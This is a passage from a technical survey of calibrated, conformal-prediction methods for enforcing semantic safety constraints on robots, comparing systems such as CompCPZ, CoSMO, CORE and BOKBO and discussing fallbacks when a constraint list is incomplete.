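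Under this rule alone, "do not move" would count as correct for almost any prohibition, so a model that always proposed it would have excellent coverage but be useless. Engineers should therefore also require the candidate to leave at least one way to complete the task whenever the reference does. If the only route past the laptop leaves 25 cm of space, the 30 cm candidate would fail this test. Standing still can also violate a constraint, such as "turn off the burner within five minutes", so S(c) has to contain whole motions over time, not just positions.

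Fisch and colleagues' theorem permits an admission function based on inclusion, though they tested their method only on text and molecules. Such a function would help most when a model tends to propose generous clearances, which exact matching would count as omissions.

### One acceptable answer or all required constraints

Fisch and colleagues needed only one acceptable answer because one good piece of evidence can settle a factual claim. A guarantee of one acceptable answer is too weak for safety constraints, as it was with KnowNo. A robot carrying water may have to stay away from the laptop, keep the cup upright and move slowly near the phone, all at once. Let R be the set of required constraints.

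Safety requires that any motion satisfying everything in the prediction set also satisfies everything in R:

⋂ S(c) over c in C(X) ⊆ ⋂ S(r) over r in R.

Intersection combines the candidates' restrictions, so "not above the laptop" and "not around the laptop" may together provide a clearance that neither provides alone.

Suppose engineers calibrate the three constraints separately and cover each with at least 95% probability. The union bound states that the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the individual failure probabilities:

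P(at least one is missing) ≤ 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15.

All three are therefore present with probability at least 85%. As with the separate questions about relations, a higher joint guarantee would require a lower error rate for each constraint, which would take more calibration scenes.

Engineers can avoid this cost by giving each scene a single score:

s = max over r in R of (min of s(x, c) over candidates c with S(c) ⊆ S(r)).

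The minimum gives the score of the best substitute on the list for each required constraint, and the maximum picks out the worst of these scores. The score in Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering similarly penalises leaving out any suitable option. If the best substitutes have scores of 0.20 for the laptop, 0.10 for the tilt and 0.65 for the phone, the scene's score is 0.65. A 95% threshold on these scene scores covers all three requirements at once. If a requirement has no substitute on the list, the scene's score is infinite and the scene counts as an omission.

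*Conf-Gen* (2026) allows the admission function to return a quality score instead of a yes or no. Engineers might use the share of required constraints that the set covers as the score, but the average can be high even when some sets have dangerous omissions. With three required constraints per scene, the average share can be 95% even if one constraint is missing in 15% of scenes.

### Calibrating each part of an instruction

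In *CompCPZ*, Zhang, Hafez and colleagues (2026) calibrate simple conditions separately and then combine them. Their system works from a person's instruction, such as "put the cup near the red plate or the blue plate, but not near the laptop".

1. GPT-4o breaks the instruction into primitives, here "near the red plate", "near the blue plate" and "near the laptop", joined by "and", "or" and "not".
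2. A detector locates the objects, and software computes the region of positions that satisfies each primitive.
3. Because the detected positions may be slightly wrong, the system builds an inner and an outer version of each region. Calibration examples determine the margin between them. The nonconformity score is the smallest margin for which the true region contains the inner one and lies inside the outer one.
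4. Software combines the regions. "And" becomes their intersection, "or" their union, and "not" everything outside. For "not", the inner and outer versions swap roles.

The system stores the regions as constrained polynomial zonotopes, a mathematical format that can describe curved shapes and shapes in several separate pieces.

If primitive i has an error rate of at most δᵢ, the union bound gives

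P(inner region ⊆ true region ⊆ outer region) ≥ 1 − Σδᵢ.

With δᵢ = 5% for each of the three primitives in the example, this is again 85%. The inner region is stricter than the true constraint, so a robot that stays inside it follows the instruction whenever the calibration holds. The implemented system uses the outer region, but a safety filter should use the inner one because the outer region may include positions that violate the constraint.

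The system's main advance is its treatment of "or". Many planners describe the allowed positions with one connected shape, such as a box around both plates, and aim for its centre, which puts the cup between the plates and near neither. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the acceptable regions are at least η apart, any connected shape containing them all also includes a point at least η/2 from every acceptable position. If the plates' regions are 40 cm apart, that point is at least 20 cm from both regions. CompCPZ keeps the regions separate, so it can choose one and switch to another if something blocks the first.

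When an instruction mentions two plates joined by "or", the person is happy with either. Two constraints in a prediction set, such as "above" and "around", instead reflect the model's uncertainty about which restriction applies, so satisfying only one of them could be unsafe.

In simulation, a robot arm using CompCPZ ended in an acceptable region in 3,367 of 3,600 trials. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the box method on instructions that allowed several regions. Only one of the two methods succeeded in 1,918 trials, and it was CompCPZ in 1,900 of those. On an instruction with a single target, both succeeded 99% of the time.

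Another test used a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot in four floor-navigation scenarios, with three trials each. CompCPZ reached an acceptable region in all 12 trials, and the box method in none. A third method, which committed to the first option mentioned, succeeded in seven. In the scenario where a rug was off limits, the box method stopped on the rug in all three trials.

A motion-capture system gave the Go2 the positions of the objects, so these trials barely tested perception. In simulation, random position errors with a standard deviation of 10 mm did no harm, but at 50 mm the success rate fell to 43%. An off-the-shelf detector had a median error of about 16 cm, and only 20% of trials succeeded with it. After the team trained a detector on simulated images of the same kinds of scene, the error fell below 1 cm and every trial succeeded.

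The guarantee also assumes that GPT-4o interprets the instruction correctly. GPT-4o produced the right number of separate regions for all 49 test instructions, but CompCPZ, like the other systems that translate instructions, misses any hazard the instruction doesn't mention. If a required primitive is missing in 8% of scenes, the lower bound for the three-part instruction falls from 85% to 77%.

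## What the robot does when no candidate fits

When KnowNo's prediction set contains two drawers, the robot has to ask which one the user meant, because it can carry out only one plan at a time. But a robot can obey several constraints at once, so when the set for the cup and the laptop contains "above" and "around", the safety filter can enforce both without asking. If the correct constraint is in the set, any motion that satisfies the whole set also satisfies that constraint. Extra candidates therefore restrict the robot's movement but don't make it less safe.

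If the correct constraint is missing, enforcing all the other candidates may still keep the water away from the laptop, but only by luck. The robot then needs a way to detect that no candidate fits, and a fallback.

### The price of enforcing a whole set

Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, measured this drawback for a simulated wheeled robot outdoors. The robot had to stay 4 metres from people, 2 metres from trucks, 1 metre from cars and half a metre from trees. Each cell of its map had a prediction set of labels from a fixed list, and the planner applied the largest distance that any label in the set required. In one scene, trees partly hid a person, and the most likely label for the person's cell was "tree". The prediction set also contained "person", so the robot stayed 4 metres away.

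Each calibration environment's score comes from its worst-labelled cell across all times on ten sample routes, so one threshold covers the whole map. The results come from 61 test environments.

| Planner | Every label covered | Missions completed safely | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely label only | 10% | 66% | 48.9 m |
| Whole set, 85% target | 87% | 95% | 69.7 m |
| Whole set, 90% target | 90% | 97% | 71.7 m |
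| Whole set, 95% target | 93% | 98% | 74.7 m |

Missions succeeded more often than the sets covered every label, probably because many labelling errors are harmless. A mislabelled cell may be far from the robot's route, or another label in its set may require a larger distance than the correct label does.

Sometimes the enforced distances block every route. The robot then moves near a cell with several possible labels to get a better view, which usually reduces the number of possible labels. At the 95% coverage target, this exploration made up 19% of the path. If it takes too long, Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest lowering the target until a route appears. This increases the risk in the scenes where the robot is least certain. Near people, stopping or asking for help would be safer.

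The list of labels and the threshold stay fixed in this system. When the team varied the number and position of the trees and changed the light to dawn or dusk, coverage fell to 80%, against a target of 90%.

### A dictionary that grows as the robot moves

CoSMO, the system that Wang and colleagues built, updates both the labels and the threshold while the robot is working.

1. An image encoder converts the camera image into vectors, and the robot stores one for each 10-centimetre cell of its map.
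2. A dictionary holds the labels discovered so far, each with a clearance, such as "table, 50 cm". It starts empty.
3. A text encoder converts each label into a vector in the same space. The nonconformity score is the cosine distance between the cell's vector and the label's.
4. The prediction set for a cell contains every label in the dictionary whose score is at or below the current threshold, Q. The robot keeps the largest clearance in the set. If the set is empty, it adds no clearance and only avoids touching the obstacle.
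5. After a delay, an expert supplies the true labels and clearances for the cells that were within 60 centimetres of the robot. New labels join the dictionary permanently. The expert can be a person or a larger model, but in the main experiments it was the simulator itself.
6. The robot uses the expert's labels to adjust Q.

For the last step, the robot finds the largest distance between any of those cells' vectors and its true label. If this exceeds Q, the robot records an error (err = 1), and otherwise a success (err = 0). It then updates a working error rate,

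α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

and sets Q to the 1 − α_{t+1} quantile of the scores so far. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, an error lowers the working rate by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005. One error therefore balances nine successes, which keeps the long-run error rate near 10%. If the working rate starts at 0.1, the recorded error rate over T steps is within 19/T of the target, or within 2 percentage points after 1,000 steps.

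This result doesn't require exchangeability, but it applies to places the robot has already passed. For the robot's current surroundings, the bound has an extra term that grows with the expert's delay and with how quickly the scores change.

With distances, the threshold also keeps working as the dictionary grows. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of labels from one to four, coverage with normalised probabilities and a fixed threshold fell from 100% to zero, while CoSMO's coverage stayed near 90%.

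### What CoSMO achieved

The team ran 2,195 navigation episodes in digital scans of real buildings. Five kinds of object counted as hazards, each with a minimum clearance, from 20 centimetres for a television to 50 for a table. An episode ended with a "semantic collision" if the robot came closer to a hazard than its minimum clearance.

| Method | Semantic collisions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
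| Geometric avoidance only | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Most likely label | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| CoSMO | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| CoSMO, all labels known from the start | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| CoSMO, with an object detector as the expert | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Largest clearance around every obstacle | 8.9% | 8.7% |

CoSMO prevented about a quarter of the collisions that occurred when the robot used the most likely label, but it also completed fewer tasks. The clearances often block doorways and corridors, and the robot got stuck in about 44% of a subset of 330 episodes. The drop in task completion depended on the layout. In an open scene, CoSMO cut collisions from 12.5% to 7.5%, while task completion barely changed, from 14.5% to 14.0%. In a cramped scene, collisions fell from 26% to 23% and task completion fell from 24.5% to 20%.

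The last row of the table suggests that wrong labels cause few of CoSMO's remaining collisions. CoSMO had collisions in 9.8% of episodes. A robot that keeps the largest clearance around every detected obstacle doesn't need labels, yet it still had collisions in 8.9%, so its collisions must have other causes, such as obstacles the camera missed.

The exact coverage target seems to matter less than one might expect. In the 330 episodes, CoSMO's collision rate was 9.1% with a 20% target, 9.4% with 40%, 10.0% with 60%, 8.2% with 80% and 10.3% with the usual 90%. One percentage point is only about three episodes, so these tests could have missed a modest effect, but they offer little evidence that higher coverage made the robot safer.

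Wang and colleagues also ran 30 trials with a Unitree Go2 robot, using an object detector as the expert. The detector's most likely label was correct 58.06% of the time, while the prediction sets contained the true label 90.73% of the time. But five trials still ended in a semantic collision, and the robot reached its goal in only 14. Each trial consists of many steps, so 90% coverage on average does not mean that 90% of trials are safe.

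### Empty sets and wrongly filled sets

CoSMO's safety proof first shows that if the true label of every nearby cell scores at or below Q, each cell's prediction set contains its true label. It follows that the largest clearance in each set is at least as large as the true label requires. The first step fails if a true label isn't in the dictionary, because the robot builds its sets only from dictionary entries, so the guarantee begins only once the expert has named every nearby hazard.

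When no candidate fits, the prediction set can be empty or can contain a wrong candidate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot approaches a laptop, the threshold Q is 0.26, and the dictionary contains only "table" and "cabinet", at distances of 0.31 and 0.35 from the laptop's vector. Both distances exceed Q, so the prediction set is empty and the robot can detect that no entry fits. If the dictionary also contains "book", with a distance of 0.24 and a clearance of 5 centimetres, the set becomes {book}, and the robot passes 5 centimetres from the laptop with no sign that anything is wrong.

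Wang and colleagues show that the guarantee also covers cells with an empty set if the robot falls back to the maximum clearance there and that clearance is large enough for every hazard, including undiscovered ones. The guarantee still does not cover sets that contain only wrong labels.

Raising the coverage target can turn the first case into the second, because it loosens the threshold and makes it more likely that some wrong label fits an unknown object. A larger dictionary has the same effect. However, a set with more wrong labels is also more likely to include one with a large clearance, which partly compensates.

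An empty set is a useful alarm when scores are distances, but scores based on probabilities that add up to 1 rarely produce one. In the earlier example with four possible answers for the cup, the robot kept every answer with a probability of at least 0.28. The set could be empty only if all four probabilities were between 0.16 and 0.28. A model that overlooks the danger above the laptop can easily give 0.81 to the keyboard constraint instead, so the set would not be empty.

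### Testing the fallback for empty sets

In most of their experiments, Wang and colleagues added no clearance when the set was empty, to isolate the effect of calibration. They then compared this with fallbacks of 20 and 50 centimetres in the 330 episodes, with the expert answering immediately or after 50 steps. Collision rates ranged from 9.4% to 12.1%, and larger fallbacks were not consistently safer. At most 6.45% of the collisions (two of 31) involved a hazard the expert had not yet named.

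This is weak evidence that fallbacks are unnecessary, because the robot had little need for them in this experiment. The expert labels everything within 60 centimetres at every step, and no hazard needs more than 50 centimetres of clearance. With no delay, the robot therefore learns each label before it can get too close, and there were no collisions before discovery. There were also only five kinds of hazard to discover, and the expert knew all of them. A household robot may meet hundreds of kinds, some of which its expert would also miss.

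### A coverage count that can overlook omissions

CoSMO's running error count has a related weakness. The robot computes each score from the true label the expert supplies later, without checking whether that label was in the dictionary when the robot built its prediction set.

Suppose the robot passes its first laptop with an empty dictionary. The expert then supplies the label "laptop", whose distance from the stored vector is 0.20. This is below a threshold of 0.26, so the robot records a success, even though its prediction set at the time was empty. The success also slightly tightens the threshold. The proof that recorded errors settle near 10% still holds, but those errors don't include this omission. If the 90.73% on the real robot was counted the same way, it could include such cases.

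Engineers could fix this by counting separately how often the dictionary lacked the true label and how often the threshold excluded a label that was in the dictionary. Adding the missing labels to the existing error count would be less useful, because each omission would loosen the threshold, and no threshold can include a label that the dictionary lacks.

### Treating a missed hazard as a failed detection

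CORE, the system in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, has no prediction set. Every few seconds, a vision-language model analyzes a new image of the scene and lists safe and unsafe regions, such as the area around a wet-floor sign. If it misses the sign in one image, it may detect it in the next. CORE therefore treats an omission as a failed detection, and its safety analysis concerns the probability that the robot reaches an unsafe region before the model has detected it.

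Let m be a lower bound on the probability that a single look detects an unsafe region. If looks are independent, k of them all fail with probability at most (1 − m)ᵏ. The proof tracks a quantity that also grows as the robot gets closer to an undetected region, and concludes that

P(the robot ever enters an unsafe region) ≤ δ.

Part of the permitted risk δ, written γ, covers situations where the bound m is wrong because the model can't recognise the hazard at all. The rest covers bad luck in other situations. The proof also assumes that the robot starts some distance from any unsafe region and looks enough times as it moves.

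To set m, the researchers tested Gemma 3 27B on 100 images, and it described the unsafe regions correctly in 85% of cases. They used 75% as a cautious lower bound. They allowed the robot 4 metres of travel at up to 0.35 metres per second and assumed about 3 seconds per answer, which gives three looks. From this they derived a certificate that 90% of trajectories are safe.

The certificate depends heavily on independence. The main text sets aside a third of the permitted risk for γ, but the appendix derives the 90% figure with γ = 0, which assumes the model is never blind to the hazard. If it is blind in 25% of situations and perfect in the rest, extra looks don't help, and the appendix gives a certificate of only 75%.

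Assuming that looks are independent would also favour a less accurate model. Gemma 3 12B described 67% of the unsafe regions correctly but took only 2.2 seconds, compared with 4.1 seconds for the larger version. The robot takes about 11 seconds to travel the 4 metres, which allows five looks with the small model and two with the large one. Under that assumption, the small model would miss a hazard 0.4% of the time (0.33⁵) and the large one 2.3% (0.15²). The small model would lose this advantage if it tended to overlook the same sign in every image. The measured 4.1 seconds is also longer than the certificate assumes, so the robot may get two looks with the large model instead of three.

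In simulation, CORE handled 28 of 30 tasks that led toward a hazard and 29 of 30 harmless ones. A version with ground-truth constraints handled 29 of the unsafe tasks and all 30 harmless ones. A version that wrote its rules before seeing the scene prevented 16.6% of the unsafe tasks, and geometric avoidance prevented none. On a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot, CORE handled 13 of 15 tasks of each type.

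These results are encouraging, but 28 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 80%, so they do not confirm the 90% certificate. When the model overlooked a hazard at a critical moment in simulation, it found the hazard on later looks, but too late to prevent the unsafe behaviour. This supports looking again, provided that the robot moves slowly enough to leave time for it.

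### Refusing to act when every option is bad

*BOKBO* (short for "Best of K Bad Options"; Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) applies calibration to a robot that samples K possible movements and carries out the highest-scoring one. If all K are unsafe, the best of them is unsafe too, so BOKBO adds a final decision about whether to act at all.

A small network estimates the risk of the chosen movement from the camera images, the state of the robot, the task and the movement itself. The robot acts only if the estimated risk is at or below a threshold. With n calibration decisions, the engineers choose the loosest threshold for which

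(number of unsafe movements carried out) / n ≤ α − 1/(n + 1).

With n = 375 and α = 5%, the threshold may let through at most 17 unsafe movements. Movements are almost always classed as unsafe because the contact force was too high. The force limit depends on the task and is based on the forces in 50 expert demonstrations, because a single limit of 50 newtons would have classed 45% of the movements as unsafe, including much normal handling of a heavy packet of butter. The adjusted limits classed 8.6% as unsafe.

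On ten simulated pick-and-place tasks, BOKBO reduced the share of executed movements that were unsafe from 8.6% to 3.1%. The robot acted in 80% of cases, and task success hardly changed, at 71% compared with 68%. A threshold chosen on separate data without a guarantee did almost as well on average (3.4% unsafe), but its unsafe share varied far more between data splits.

The stated guarantee is stronger than the calibration rule supports. The theorem limits the unsafe share of the movements the robot carries out, but the rule counts unsafe movements as a share of all decisions, including those where the robot did nothing. *SCP-NL2TL* treats formulas similarly. If the robot acts in 78% of cases, a 5% limit on all decisions allows up to 6.4% of its movements to be unsafe. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) avoids this problem by setting separate requirements for how often a system acts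 and for its risk when it does. In Singh and colleagues' main result, the unsafe share of executed movements stayed within 5% in 86% of random splits.

Some tasks also fell below that average. With one threshold for all tasks, the limit held in only 71% of splits for a task with a ketchup bottle. Setting a separate threshold for each task raised the lowest figure for any task to 93%, but the robot then acted in 74% of cases instead of 80%. When the team left the ketchup task out of the network's training data, 9.4% of the executed movements were unsafe and the limit held in only 42% of splits.

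Disagreement between the K samples was useless as a warning sign when the team created the samples by adding random noise to one movement. It had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise but almost none with safety. Disagreement became somewhat informative when the variety came from the model's own sampling. A robot that collects constraints by rewording its prompt could have a similar problem, because differences between the lists may reflect the wording more than uncertainty about the scene.

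BOKBO has two gaps in handling missing constraints. It learns only from the kinds of harm that engineers have labelled, so a network trained on contact forces would not flag carrying water over a laptop as harmful. And when it refuses to act, it switches to a fallback that Singh and colleagues do not specify.

### How often a robot must fall back

Engineers could use the same approach for candidate lists. They would label each calibration scene by whether its list lacked a required constraint, train a network to predict this, and use the fallback when the predicted risk was too high.

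There is a limit to how rarely such a robot could fall back. Suppose a share μ of all lists are incomplete, and the engineers want at most a share α of the lists that the robot acts on to be incomplete. Even a perfect detector must trigger the fallback in at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of scenes. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a general form of this limit and uses it to check in advance whether a target is practical.

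If 8% of lists are incomplete and the target is 5%, the robot must refuse to act in at least 3.2% of cases. If a third are incomplete, as the *IS-Bench* results might suggest, the minimum is about 30%. A robot with a real detector has to refuse more often than the minimum. BOKBO's reduction from 8.6% to 3.1% required refusals in at least 5.7% of cases, but the robot refused in 20%, so most of its refusals came from imperfect predictions of which movements were unsafe.

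Drawing more candidates helps as well. When Singh and colleagues increased K from 4 to 16, the refusal rate fell from 26% to 19%.

### Stopping, asking, keeping clear or carrying on

Once the robot suspects that its list is incomplete, it has four main options.

| Fallback | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Anything that further movement would endanger | Anything already in danger where the robot stands | The task |
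| Ask a person | Anything the person notices and can describe | Hazards the person also misses | Waiting and attention |
| Keep the maximum clearance | Unknown objects that only need distance | Hazards involving tilt, speed or the order of steps | Blocked routes |
| Use geometric avoidance only | Objects the robot might touch | Every hazard that depends on meaning | No extra detours |

Whether stopping is safe depends on where the robot stops. Staying put is harmless if the cup is still on the counter, but an arm already holding the water above the laptop needs to move away.

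*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to a rejected command in simulation. The robot had to avoid bringing a metal object close to both terminals of a battery at once, which could cause a short circuit. Its task completion rate was 28 to 30 percentage points lower when it held its position after a rejected command than when it retreated, and the hazard occurred no less often. Holding probably does badly because the robot stays next to the hazard while its control policy keeps outputting similar movements.

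Two other responses changed the original command as little as possible, which is what most safety filters aim to do. Both left substantially more hazards than retreating did. The choice of response mattered more than the exact shape of the forbidden region. However, Cao and colleagues gave every filter the right constraint, so their results apply only once a hazard has been identified.

A robot can also try several fallbacks in turn. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) propose that the robot first brake, then reverse to the last position where it had an acceptable movement, then generate more options, and finally ask a person to take over. They recommend reporting how often the robot reaches each stage alongside its collision rate, because a robot that constantly stops can look very safe.

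Their sequence begins when no proposed movement satisfies the known constraints. A missing constraint makes more movements appear acceptable, so the sequence is less likely to start. For example, a robot that lacks the rule about water above laptops would find plenty of routes that appear acceptable and never start the sequence. To handle omissions, the sequence also needs a trigger based on the constraint list itself, such as an empty prediction set, a "not listed" answer or a high estimate of missing mass.

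Of the four options, only asking a person can supply the missing constraint, as with KnowNo's option E. It works best before the robot picks up the cup, when waiting is safe and the person has time to look at the counter.

Maximum clearance suits a robot working alone in a spacious room. Applying it everywhere reduced the share of completed tasks in the CoSMO experiments from 13.8% to 8.7%, but applying it only where the prediction set is empty should cause a smaller drop. For an arm carrying a cup of water, the forbidden region would have to extend above each unknown object as well as around it, which might leave no route across a crowded counter. Maximum clearance also wouldn't keep the cup upright.

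Geometric avoidance is the easiest fallback to choose by accident, because a filter that adds no constraint when it receives an empty set behaves this way. In the CORE experiments, geometric avoidance completed every harmless task and prevented none of the unsafe ones. It is a reasonable default for a robot carrying nothing among sturdy furniture, but a poor one for a robot carrying water.

None of these fallbacks helps when the set is filled wrongly, because nothing triggers them. The only protection then is a rule that applies whatever is in the set. For example, the filter could forbid carrying an open container of liquid above any object on the counter, whether or not the robot recognises it. This would protect the laptop even if the model had labelled it as a book, and would not restrict the robot when it carries a dry sponge.
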